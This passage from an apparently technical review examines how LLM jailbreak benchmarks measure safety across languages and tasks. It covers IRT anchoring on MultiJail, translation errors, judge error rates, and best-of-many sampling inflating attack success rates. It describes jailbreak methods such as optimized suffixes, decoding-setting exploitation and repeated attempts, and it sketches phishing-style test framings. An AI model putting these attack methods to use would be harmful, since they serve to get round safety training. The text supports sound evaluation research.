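The γ and τ terms can also account for the same difference. If every prompt were one unit harder in Swahili, the IRT model could represent this with γ at 1, or with γ at zero and every τ at 1. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues held τ very close to zero for 40 anchor prompts. To choose the anchors, they excluded prompts that were almost always or almost never handled safely, compared English with each other language using Lord's chi-square, and kept the prompts with the smallest average differences.

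For the other 275 prompts, they used a "horseshoe" prior, a starting assumption that most gaps are near zero but a few may be large. It pulls small gaps strongly toward zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged, unless the data support a different estimate.

### Models that were least safe in English

The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one of xAI's Grok configurations. It was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Across the Grok configurations, the ASR was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which is the more familiar pattern.

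The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, each run at up to four settings that control how random its responses are. Two settings of the same model usually gave almost identical values of θ. When Zhang and colleagues used only one configuration per base model, six of the 16 were least safe in English. That is about the same share as among all 61 configurations, but it is much weaker evidence about models in general. English was also the least safe language for the whole pool, partly because Grok was unusually unsafe and made up a quarter of the pool.

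The reversal also appeared on XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues describe both benchmarks as English-authored, but most of XSafety's prompts were originally written in Chinese. This strengthens their case, because the reversal can't simply be due to prompts working best in their original language.

However, they weren't the same 22 configurations. On XSafety, eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations were least safe in English, which makes a fixed difference between developers a less convincing explanation. The language in which a model is least safe seems to depend partly on the prompts, although the XSafety results are also noisier because they are based on one response per prompt.

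### Gaps for individual prompts

Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili. In Javanese, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages.

Even with the prior, large DIF is normal in MultiJail by the ETS standard. The median gap had an absolute value of 0.46, compared with a standard deviation of 0.70 for θ across configurations. For a prompt with the average discrimination of 2.72, a gap of 0.46 gives a delta of about 2.9 on the ETS scale, nearly twice the cutoff for large DIF.

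Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps are more common for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. They connect this with earlier work in which models represented physical concepts less consistently across languages. Theft ranks first, with 18 of the 100 largest gaps and an average gap of 4.02 across those 18.

But at least eight of those 18 entries are translations of one prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car. Their gaps range from 2.4 to 8.6. Without them, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination's 2.17. Child abuse, which ranks second, has only two entries, and one is a Bengali prompt with a serious translation error. Weapons still averages 2.70 over 16 entries, so some of the pattern may be real, but the highest averages depend on very few prompts.

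### Mistranslation and cultural mismatch

In the Bengali version, hot-wiring a car became warming one up. The other Bengali error changed a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, drugging someone's drink became secretly drinking it. A model that answers these mistranslated questions may be responding correctly to a harmless request, but a judge who expects the original request could count the answer as unsafe.

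Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which is a lot for a dataset meant to be translated by native speakers. Six of the poor translations were among the 50 prompts with the largest gaps, while Zhang and colleagues would have expected about two by chance.

Automated translation quality scores nonetheless explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10 with τ. The native speakers' ratings had an even weaker correlation, at −0.01.

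Poor translations can still do substantial damage. The average gap was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. But only 4% of the rated translations were poor, so they can't account for much of the total variation even if each one badly distorts its own item. The automated scores are also unreliable. Their average within-language correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese. Errors in a quality score weaken its correlation with anything else.

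Some prompts had large gaps despite perfect translations. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no close equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the translation kept the meaning, but the request seemed less threatening or had a different tone. These explanations are plausible, but the native speakers looked only at prompts with large gaps, so requests about the FBI or American cities may be just as common among prompts that work the same way in every language.

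### Incomprehension and the judge

A model that doesn't understand Javanese may look safe because it gives no useful answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, the only model family that showed signs of the problem. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find responses that showed Grok had not understood the language, which made up about 2% of its responses in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing them raised the attack success rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still far below the 22.3% for English.

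The check would miss subtler cases because it counted any response that engaged with the request as genuine. A model with weak Javanese might comply but produce instructions too vague to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of responses from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which is better evidence that the models really refused more in those languages.

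GPT-5.2 judged whether responses were safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers also scored 300 responses and agreed with its verdicts 93% and 97% of the time. This supports the overall ASR but is weak evidence about any one language, because the sample had only 30 responses per language and, with ASRs this low, probably only a few of those were unsafe. Agreement in Swahili was perfect, but the researchers used Google Translate to read those responses.

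Claude and Gemini models also judged 9,450 of the responses. The three judges disagreed more often on the 100 prompts with the largest gaps (17.7% of verdicts) than on the rest (9.8%). Across all prompts, the correlation between disagreement and gap size was only 0.10, so judging errors probably explain some extreme gaps but not the general pattern. The judges disagreed most often in Javanese (16.0%), where large gaps were also most common.

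### How far to trust the anchors

The sizes of the gaps depend on the 40 anchor prompts, which Zhang and colleagues selected using the same responses they then fitted the IRT model to. They first tried standard purification, but it left no anchors once they had removed the uninformative prompts. By that strict test, none of the remaining prompts worked the same way in all ten languages, so the 40 anchors are only the least variable prompts available.

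Zhang and colleagues checked their choice of anchors with logistic regression, which does not need an IRT scale. The median chi-square was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates. The usual cutoff for this test is 5.99, so even a typical anchor showed significant DIF. The test may exaggerate significance here because the data contain many responses from few base models. The effect sizes avoid this problem, and they barely differed between the two groups, with R² increasing by 0.056 for the anchors and 0.063 for the rest. The anchors looked worse than the other candidates on the Mantel-Haenszel delta, a result they attribute to instability in that test.

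The regression also detected non-uniform DIF, or unequal discrimination across languages. Anchors showed it in an average of three of the nine other languages, and the remaining candidates in an average of 5.6. The IRT model gives each prompt the same α in every language, so it assumes equal discrimination, the counterpart of metric invariance. These results suggest that this assumption is often wrong. If it is, a single τ can't fully describe how a prompt changes between languages.

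Zhang and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. Their method chose good anchors when the DIF ran equally in both directions. When half the prompts had DIF and all of it made them harder, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mix of directions like the one they estimated for MultiJail, the share of faulty anchors ranged from 2.5% to 27%, depending on how many prompts had DIF. They acknowledge that their estimate of this mix depends on their anchors.

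As another test, Zhang and colleagues refitted the IRT model with each of the nine other languages replacing English as the reference. The rankings of models by θ stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The lists of the 100 largest gaps changed much more. Their average overlap was 0.38 (shared entries divided by distinct entries across both lists), which means that about 55 of the 100 were shared.

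A developer who wanted to repair the 100 worst prompts would replace almost half the list after switching to another reference language. Some change is unavoidable because the reference language can't have gaps of its own, and the two lists still share far more prompts than the three or four expected by chance. The refits kept the same 40 anchors, which the researchers had chosen by comparing each language with English, so they don't test the choice of anchors.

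Some of the gaps may come more from the English prompts than from the translations. If the English version of a prompt is unusually easy to recognize as harmful, the prompt will look too hard in all nine other languages. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of patterns in the gaps, the largest component affected all nine languages about equally, as this explanation predicts. "Hot-wire" may be an example, because the English word strongly suggests theft, while a translation that describes starting a car with its wires may not.

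### One dominant factor, but not in each language

Before fitting the IRT model, Zhang and colleagues ran a factor analysis and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the largest factor explains, was 7.37 times the second, and they required a ratio of at least 3. On XSafety the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline, though the noise from using one response per prompt would also lower it.

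The higher ratio seems to conflict with the evidence from HarmBench and the comparison of eight benchmarks, which needed more than one dimension. But MultiJail contains only harmful requests, not the harmless ones on which caution can reduce helpfulness. Smaller factors can also exist alongside a dominant one. The number of base models also limits the result, because an analysis of 16 models from five developers can find only the differences that exist among them. If Grok is much less safe than the others on nearly every prompt, that contrast alone could produce a large first factor.

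Zhang and colleagues do not report a factor analysis for any single language, so they have not tested configural invariance across languages. The pooled data could show one dominant factor even if models' responses to requests about weapons and fraud reflected one tendency in English but two weakly related ones in Javanese. Testing this would require fitting the factor model separately in each language and comparing the loadings, but 16 base models are too few to do this well.

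### Predicting responses the model has not seen

A good measurement model should also predict new responses. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the IRT model does this with the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher probability of being safe to a random safe response than to a random unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Held-out data | IRT with τ | IRT without τ | Safe rate by prompt and language |
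|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The gain from τ in the first row is good evidence that the gaps are repeatable, but it doesn't show what causes them, since a mistranslation produces the same error every time. That row is also the easiest test, because the data used to fit the IRT model often include the same base model's response to the same prompt at another setting.

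IRT's impressive result in the second row comes from an uneven comparison. A safe rate for each prompt and language is useless in a language with no data, whereas IRT can use each prompt's difficulty in other languages. A fairer baseline would be each prompt's average safe rate across the other languages, which Zhang and colleagues did not include. The gaps contribute nothing to this result, because τ cannot be estimated for a language without responses. In the third row, where a whole family is missing, the simple safe rate does better than IRT.

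### Refusal directions shared across languages

Studies of models' activations can help show whether refusal is the same process in different languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the direction associated with refusal in several languages. The directions were roughly parallel, and changing a model's activations along the English direction also changed its refusals in other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects.

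The models separated harmful and harmless prompts less clearly outside English. For Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of this separation (maximum 1) was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai. Wang and colleagues conclude that models share a way of refusing across languages but often fail to recognize when to use it. The Yoruba results fit this explanation less well, because Llama's ASR was highest in Yoruba even though the separation, at 0.32, was better than in German.

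Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested refusal directions in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model. The Belarusian direction worked much like the English one. The model refused few harmful requests in Bashkir or Tajik to begin with, and directions calculated from those languages had no reliable effect, even within the same language. Harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated in both languages. Languages therefore seem to share a refusal mechanism only if safety training has reached them.

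These results make it more plausible that one θ can describe a model in English, German and Thai, and less plausible that it can do so in Bashkir. They do not establish configural invariance, which concerns how models differ from one another, not how each one works internally. The results also depend on the quality of the machine translation, because any reader may find it hard to recognize a mistranslated prompt as harmful. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

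### Whether δ measures safety or the test

In the IRT model, δ is meant to capture a real change in a model's safety, while γ and τ capture changes in the test. The data can't fully separate the two. When a shift affects every prompt equally, the responses fit either explanation, so only the prior assumptions determine how much of a shift shared by all models is attributed to δ and how much to γ.

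In the published estimates, the average δ outside English was about −0.26, which taken alone means that models are less safe in other languages. But Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as harder in another language than in English if its τ exceeds the absolute value of γ. This rule is correct only when γ is negative, meaning that the other language makes prompts easier to handle safely. The two terms therefore have opposite effects on estimated safety, and neither average can be interpreted without the other. An error that affected all the anchors in one language would also shift both averages.

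Differences in δ between models are more reliable, because a shift shared by all models cancels out. Outside English, δ was mostly positive for Grok and DeepSeek and negative for GPT and Claude. All the models received the same translations, so a mistranslation that made a prompt harder for every model can't explain why some became safer and others less safe. A measurement error specific to one model still could, for example if a judge misread that model's style of refusal in Bengali. For Grok, a real difference is the more likely explanation, given the checks on incomprehension and the side-by-side reading of responses.

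The cause of that difference is unknown. Weak recognition of harm could explain why GPT models do worse in Swahili, but not why Grok did worse in English, the language in which a model should recognize harm best. Grok's developer may have trained it to be more permissive in English, or the model may be more cautious in languages it knows less well. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

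Even when δ comes from poor comprehension, whether it is a measurement error depends on the construct. Suppose a model would normally refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but fails to recognize the request in Yoruba and answers it. If the construct is the model's tendency to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful, the Yoruba score is misleading because it also measures language ability. If the construct is how safely the model behaves with people who write in Yoruba, the answer is a real safety failure, and adjusting the score for comprehension would hide it.

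## How unequal measurement distorts comparisons of tasks and models

Readers who compare models, tasks or languages can usually rely only on published attack success rates (ASRs). According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two ASRs is sound only if both estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence) and each estimates its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

How much these conditions matter depends on the claim. Suppose one model has an ASR of 40% on a test and another has 65%. The descriptive claim that the second model received more unsafe verdicts on this test is true regardless of these conditions. The inferential claim that the result extends to other harmful requests requires a fair sample of prompts and correct verdicts. The evaluative claim that the second model is less safe also requires the ASR to be a sensible measure of safety.

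Chouldechova and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient, so a comparison that fails one of them lacks support but may still be right. An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), made the stronger claim that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is easier to defend, because some errors affect both sides of a comparison equally and cancel out.

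### One attempt against the best of 392

A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, had an attack success rate of 31%. Generation exploitation, which changes only the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a rate of 89%. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the GCG figure is based on one response per prompt, while the generation exploitation figure is based on the most promising of 392. Huang and colleagues drew eight responses at each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to select the one that would be judged.

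If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A model that complies on 1% of attempts therefore has an ASR of 1% by the first method and 98% by the second. Both figures can be accurate, as can the average and exposure rates for reworded requests, but the gap between them isn't evidence that one jailbreak is better than the other.

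A model's average single-attempt ASR doesn't determine its best-of-many rate. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of single attempts. The first always complies with 20 prompts out of 100 and never with the rest, so its best-of-50 rate is still 20%. The second has a 20% chance of complying on each attempt at each prompt, so its best-of-50 rate is almost 100%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. As they raised the temperature, which makes responses more random, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. The best-of-49 rate rose at much lower temperatures, because more prompts had at least a small chance of success. They also sent 160 plain requests to the 7B version 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that also counted the best of about 50 attempts, the strongest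 of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same 7B model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition probably explains much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

Comparisons of harm categories can fail the first condition too. Chouldechova and colleagues liken them to giving someone a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. They make an exception for prompts that represent what people ask a deployed system. If a company drew representative samples of requests from its English and Hindi users, a higher ASR in Hindi would mean that the model misbehaves more often with the harmful requests it receives in Hindi, though not necessarily that its safety training is weaker in that language.

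### From judging errors to a biased score

Even when two rates estimate the same kind of quantity, the prompts or the judge can make them inaccurate. The 160 requests in the jailbreak study were meant to violate AI providers' usage policies, but one is about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Ten of the requests concern political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues consider compliance a clear violation of OpenAI's policy for only one of them. The jailbreak study reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as a failure to enforce that policy.

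The effect of the judge's errors can be calculated. Let α be the probability that a response is unsafe by the ideal standard. (This α is unrelated to the discrimination parameter in the multilingual IRT model.) The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses it marks as unsafe, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses it marks as unsafe.

An unsafe verdict can come about in two ways. Either the response is unsafe and the judge catches it, which has probability TPR × α, or the response is safe and the judge flags it anyway, which has probability FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives

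expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures determine the judge's error rates. Since half the responses are unsafe, the accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, and the expected ASR is the average of TPR and FPR. For A, TPR − FPR is therefore 0.60 and TPR + FPR is 0.92.

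| System | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of A's unsafe responses and wrongly flags more of B's safe ones. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference. With 200 prompts per system, the 14-point gap would be statistically significant, and adding prompts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

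*Noisy but Valid* (2026) writes the same relationship as a straight line:

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The FPR is the intercept, and TPR − FPR is the slope, which acts as a loading. In the example, both slopes are 0.60 but the intercepts are 0.16 and 0.30, so scalar invariance fails. B's true rate would have to be about 23 points lower than A's for the two to get the same score. Prompt difficulty changes α for a model with a given θ, and the judge then changes the ASR for a given α.

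### When shared errors cancel

If the judge has the same error rates for two models, the intercepts cancel when we subtract one measured ASR from the other, so the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by the slope, TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, but the safer model still has the lower measured ASR.

Ratios are more sensitive to judge errors. With the same judge, true rates of 10% and 2% become expected ASRs of 17% and 11.4%, so a fivefold difference looks like a 1.5-fold one. This is a problem for the grades in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which mostly depend on a system's unsafe rate divided by that of a fixed reference system. Maple and colleagues intend the division to offset part of the error that all systems share. But a ratio of 5 earns the grade "poor", and a ratio just under 1.5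 earns "good", so when true rates are low, false positives that affect every system equally can still change the grades.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect, but the two kinds of error also cancel at one particular true rate. For a judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, that rate is one third. Below it, false alarms outnumber misses and the ASR is too high; above it, the ASR is too low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that very low rates are sensitive to false positives. If 0.1% of items truly violate a policy, an FPR of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate. Many current models fail on only a few percent of direct harmful requests, so false positives matter much more than misses in these tests.

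A judge's false positives have a larger effect when a score counts the best of many attempts. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its safe ones at random. Its best-of-392 rate would be about 98%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

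The same study concludes that judges are barely better than a coin flip at recognizing successful attacks, which is too pessimistic for ordinary benchmarks. Its human raters labeled 6,642 responses, all of which a first judge had already flagged as harmful, and considered 1,437 of them harmful. The raters therefore never saw most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The correction removes false positives but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed.

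When the error rates are known, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But the error rates used in the correction have to come from responses like the ones in the test. According to Maple and colleagues, the MLCommons judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. With those error rates, even a perfectly safe system would have an expected measured attack success rate of 37.9%. Yet the average unsafe rate was 11.08% on plain prompts and 18.65% under attack, and correcting the second figure gives an impossible true rate of −42%. The judge's false alarm rate must have been far lower in the benchmark itself than the published 37.9%. One likely reason is that the published rate comes from 859 human-labeled responses to only 15 underlying requests, and those responses may have included fewer easy refusals.

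### A judge that errs more in one task or language

Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 20% everywhere and only the judge's error rates change:

| Test | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in English | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Translation in English, harmless translations often flagged | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Direct questions in Swahili, harmful answers often missed | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
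| Direct questions in Swahili, refusals often misread | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The model looks much less safe when it translates than when it answers questions. In Swahili it looks either slightly safer or much less safe than in English, depending on which mistake the judge makes. We therefore can't predict the direction of the bias just from knowing that a judge is "worse in Swahili".

The best evidence on the direction of judges' errors comes from *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages and had people check the judge's verdicts. The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in English and three other languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful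 content, and the judge passed it. In one case, a model explained how to run a DNA test on another person's hair, and the judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning.

Errors of this kind lower the TPR, so the judge's scores alone would make models look too safe, probably more so in Japanese than in English. If all the disagreements in Japanese were misses, the judge would understate the unsafe rate by 18.9 points. By the human verdicts, no language was more than about 10–15 points less safe than English, so errors that large could have hidden the whole difference. Vij and colleagues avoided this by reporting the human verdicts. But most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, so some of the disagreements may be human mistakes.

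Other studies found smaller differences. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, reports an average agreement of 0.63 out of 1 after allowing for chance, and attributes many of the differences to borderline cases. This suggests that gross errors are less of a concern, but borderline cases can still bias a comparison if the judge tends to pass them in one language and fail them in another.

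Often there is no way to check whether an LLM judge is equally reliable across languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes several studies that pool the judge's reliability across languages or don't measure it at all. One study reports a correlation of 0.948 with expert graders for two languages combined, which could hide a weaker correlation in one language.

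### Averages that depend on the mix of tasks

Many benchmarks report a single average over several tasks or languages, and a bias in one of them then carries over into the total. The four-task rates from *Multitask Mayhem* show how much can depend on the weights. These are average ASRs in percent, calculated from the rates that Jan and colleagues published for the unmodified models:

| Weighting | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
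|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks equal | 38.9 | 37.3 | 11.4 |
| Translation left out | 21.3 | 39.9 | 10.4 |
| Translation counted twice | 49.5 | 35.7 | 12.0 |

With equal weights on the four tasks, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B look about equally safe. Without translation, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) is nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's. If translation counts twice, GPT-4o-mini's ASR is almost 14 points higher than Llama's. When the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally, GPT-4o-mini starts to look less safe than Llama once translation makes up 23% of the total, which is just below its 25% share under equal weights.

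Each model's behavior is the same in every row. The order depends on the weight given to translation, the one task on which GPT-4o-mini did worse than Llama. Designers often set the weights unintentionally, by how many prompts they write for each task. A company that builds a translation tool has a reason to give translation more weight than someone worried about malware would.

A few verdicts could also change the equal-weights ranking. If four of GPT-4o-mini's 49 translations changed from unsafe to safe, its average would drop below Llama's. Jan and colleagues checked their judge separately for each model but not for each task. The judge disagreed with the human majority on about 16 of GPT-4o-mini's 205 responses. If these disagreements were spread across the tasks, they would have little effect on any one task's rate, but if all 16 were translations, the translation rate could be off by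 up to 33 points.

Gemini 1.5 Flash has the lowest ASR, or ties for it, on every task. All three models scored zero on text generation, so Gemini ranks best under any weighting that gives some weight to another task.

### Comparing two tasks or two languages

A failure of scalar invariance is enough to bias the difference between one model's scores on two tasks. Harder prompts or a stricter judge in translation make the model look less safe as a translator than it is, and a judge that misses harmful code makes it look safer as a programmer than it is. These biases don't cancel when the scores are compared, because the scores come from different prompts, which the judge may treat differently.

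Comparing two models can help because, if translation adds the same number of points to both models' ASRs, that amount cancels out when we compare how much each ASR rises from direct questions to translation. As the earlier examples showed, this comparison requires metric invariance and works badly for scores near 0% or 100%.

Comparisons between languages have the same weakness, and mistranslation, incomprehension and judging errors can bias scores in opposite directions. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 20% in English and 30% in Swahili. The judge's false positive rate is 0.05 in both languages, but its true positive rate is 0.95 in English and 0.60 in Swahili. The expected attack success rates are then 23% in English and 21.5% in Swahili, so the model looks slightly safer in Swahili even though it is less safe. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that safety training carries over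 between languages.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using an identical procedure in both languages is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. Their example is a test for toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition of toxicity for English and French but different ways of detecting it in each. By the same reasoning, a separately tuned judge for each language may give a fairer comparison than one judge with the same instructions for both, as long as the separate judges apply the same standard.

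### Comparing two models

Two models evaluated on the same test get the same prompts, translations and judge, so errors that affect both equally do not change their ranking. Comparisons between models are therefore often more reliable than comparisons between tasks.

The bias arises when something gives one model a more favorable intercept, which makes it look too safe. Training on prompts like the benchmark's can do this, and so can the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models, so Claude looked less safe than it was. They also cite evidence that attack success rates fall as responses get longer. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer is unlikely to make it harmless, so the judge probably misses more harm in long responses, which makes models that write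 at length look too safe.

Such errors can reverse a ranking. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. At least one judge must be wrong about which model is safer, but we can't tell which from these figures alone. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed study of prompts and scorers found similar changes in order among models in the middle of its rankings.

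The prompts can also be unfair to one model. One attack in the MLCommons benchmark used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and that model was also one of the systems tested. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after the test and warn that it may make Qwen look more vulnerable than it is. However, the attack made up only about one eleventh of Qwen's results, and they concluded that removing it would not change Qwen's grade.

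### Before and after safety training

A developer who tests a model before and after safety training uses the same prompts, and often the same judge, so the difficulty of the test should cancel out. But a judge with constant error rates will still understate the improvement. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, a fall in the true rate from 30% to 10% is measured as a fall from 31% to 17%. The measured improvement is 14 points instead of 20, a reduction of less than half instead of two-thirds.

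Training can also make a benchmark measure two versions of a model differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer whose training data comes to include the benchmark, which makes it useless for comparing the old version with the new one. Because the new version has been trained on the prompts, its ASR falls further than its unsafe rate on other requests. The benchmark therefore overstates the improvement, which is a failure of scalar invariance between the two versions.

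A change in style can have the same effect. Suppose the true unsafe rate stays at 30%, but after training the model opens its harmful answers with a warning. If this lowers the judge's TPR from 0.90 to 0.60 and the FPR stays at 0.05, the expected ASR falls from 30.5% to 21.5%. The developer would report a nine-point improvement even though the model is no safer. A change in style can also raise the measured ASR, for example if the judge searches for stock refusal phrases and training teaches the model to explain why it is refusing instead of using them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that some apparent advances may be evaluation artifacts for reasons like these.

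Comparisons over time are much harder when the benchmark changes. Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate of text models by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, but by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution against reading the drop as progress, because the new version has different systems, prompts, attacks and judges. Among the three smaller systems in version 1.0, the average rise was still about 21 points. The overall figure is low mainly because the average change for the five large systems works out at roughly zero.

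Three of those large systems had lower unsafe rates under attack than on plain prompts. They may have recognized the attacks and refused, failed to understand the disguised requests, or complied in a form that the judge could not decode. Only the first would indicate robust safety, but the ASR would be the same in all three cases.

### What a fixed benchmark can still show

A defender of benchmarks could reply that most users only want to know how models did on a fixed set of prompts under a fixed judge, which the ASR measures, and don't need a θ on a perfect scale. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such descriptive claims, which don't require invariance. They also note that red teaming is often meant to find examples rather than to measure anything. A single transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon proves that the model can do so, regardless of its ASR.

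Narrow claims can be useful. A developer who runs the same 200 prompts on every new version and sees the ASR rise from 2% to 9% has good reason to read the 14 or so additional failures before release. If the judge merely misread a new style of refusal, the check has taken only an afternoon. The same numbers become a problem in a public ranking or a procurement guideline, because readers will take them as evidence about safety in general and probably won't see the responses.

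Some broader comparisons also hold under worst-case assumptions about the judge's errors. In the tests by Jan and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered about 24 of the 205 harmful prompts and GPT-4o-mini about 80. The judge disagreed with the human majority on about six of Gemini's responses and 16 of GPT-4o-mini's. Even if all these errors had favored Gemini, the corrected counts would be about 30 and 64, so Gemini clearly answered fewer of these prompts. The same check can't show whether GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B answered more, because Llama also answered about 80 prompts and the judge disagreed with the human majority on 13 of its responses.

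## How comparability can be tested and what limits the tests

Nobody has collected the data needed to test whether a safety benchmark measures the same thing across both tasks and languages. MultiJail presents the same requests in ten languages but has no summarization, translation or coding tasks. Chu and colleagues used the same harmful texts in nine tasks but tested only nine models. A study that tests this would have to vary task and language together, on many more models.

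### One harmful goal in every framing and language

Suppose researchers write 120 harmful goals, 20 in each of six areas such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and put every goal into five task framings and five languages. That makes 25 combinations, or cells. If the goal is to trick a bank's customer out of her password, the user could ask the model to:

- write the email;
- translate a phishing guide from a language he can't read;
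- summarize the steps in a long guide;
- write code that collects the stolen passwords;
- pick which of five draft emails would fool the most customers.

The last of these is a classification task in which answering helps the criminal. If the user asked only whether an email was fraudulent, the safe response would be to answer, and the score would measure a different construct.

Each framing needs its own written criterion for failure. An email fails if a criminal could send it with little editing, and a summary fails if it keeps the steps that make the scam work. These criteria apply the same standard to every framing, which is whether the response gave the user practical help he didn't already have. Each goal also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a bank's warning to its customers, so that the researchers can tell whether a model is using good judgment or is only being cautious.

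People should screen the goals before testing any model on them. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, according to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. One of the prompts asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

The study also needs several judges, because changing the judge can change which model looks safer, and human raters have to check the judges in every cell. To estimate a true positive rate of about 0.80 to within ten percentage points, the raters need about 60 unsafe responses per cell. If 5% of responses are unsafe, that would take a random sample of 1,200. Raters can label fewer responses if the study oversamples those that at least one judge flagged, adds some that none flagged, and weights the results accordingly. With 60 safe responses per cell as well, they would label at least 3,000 responses across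 all cells.

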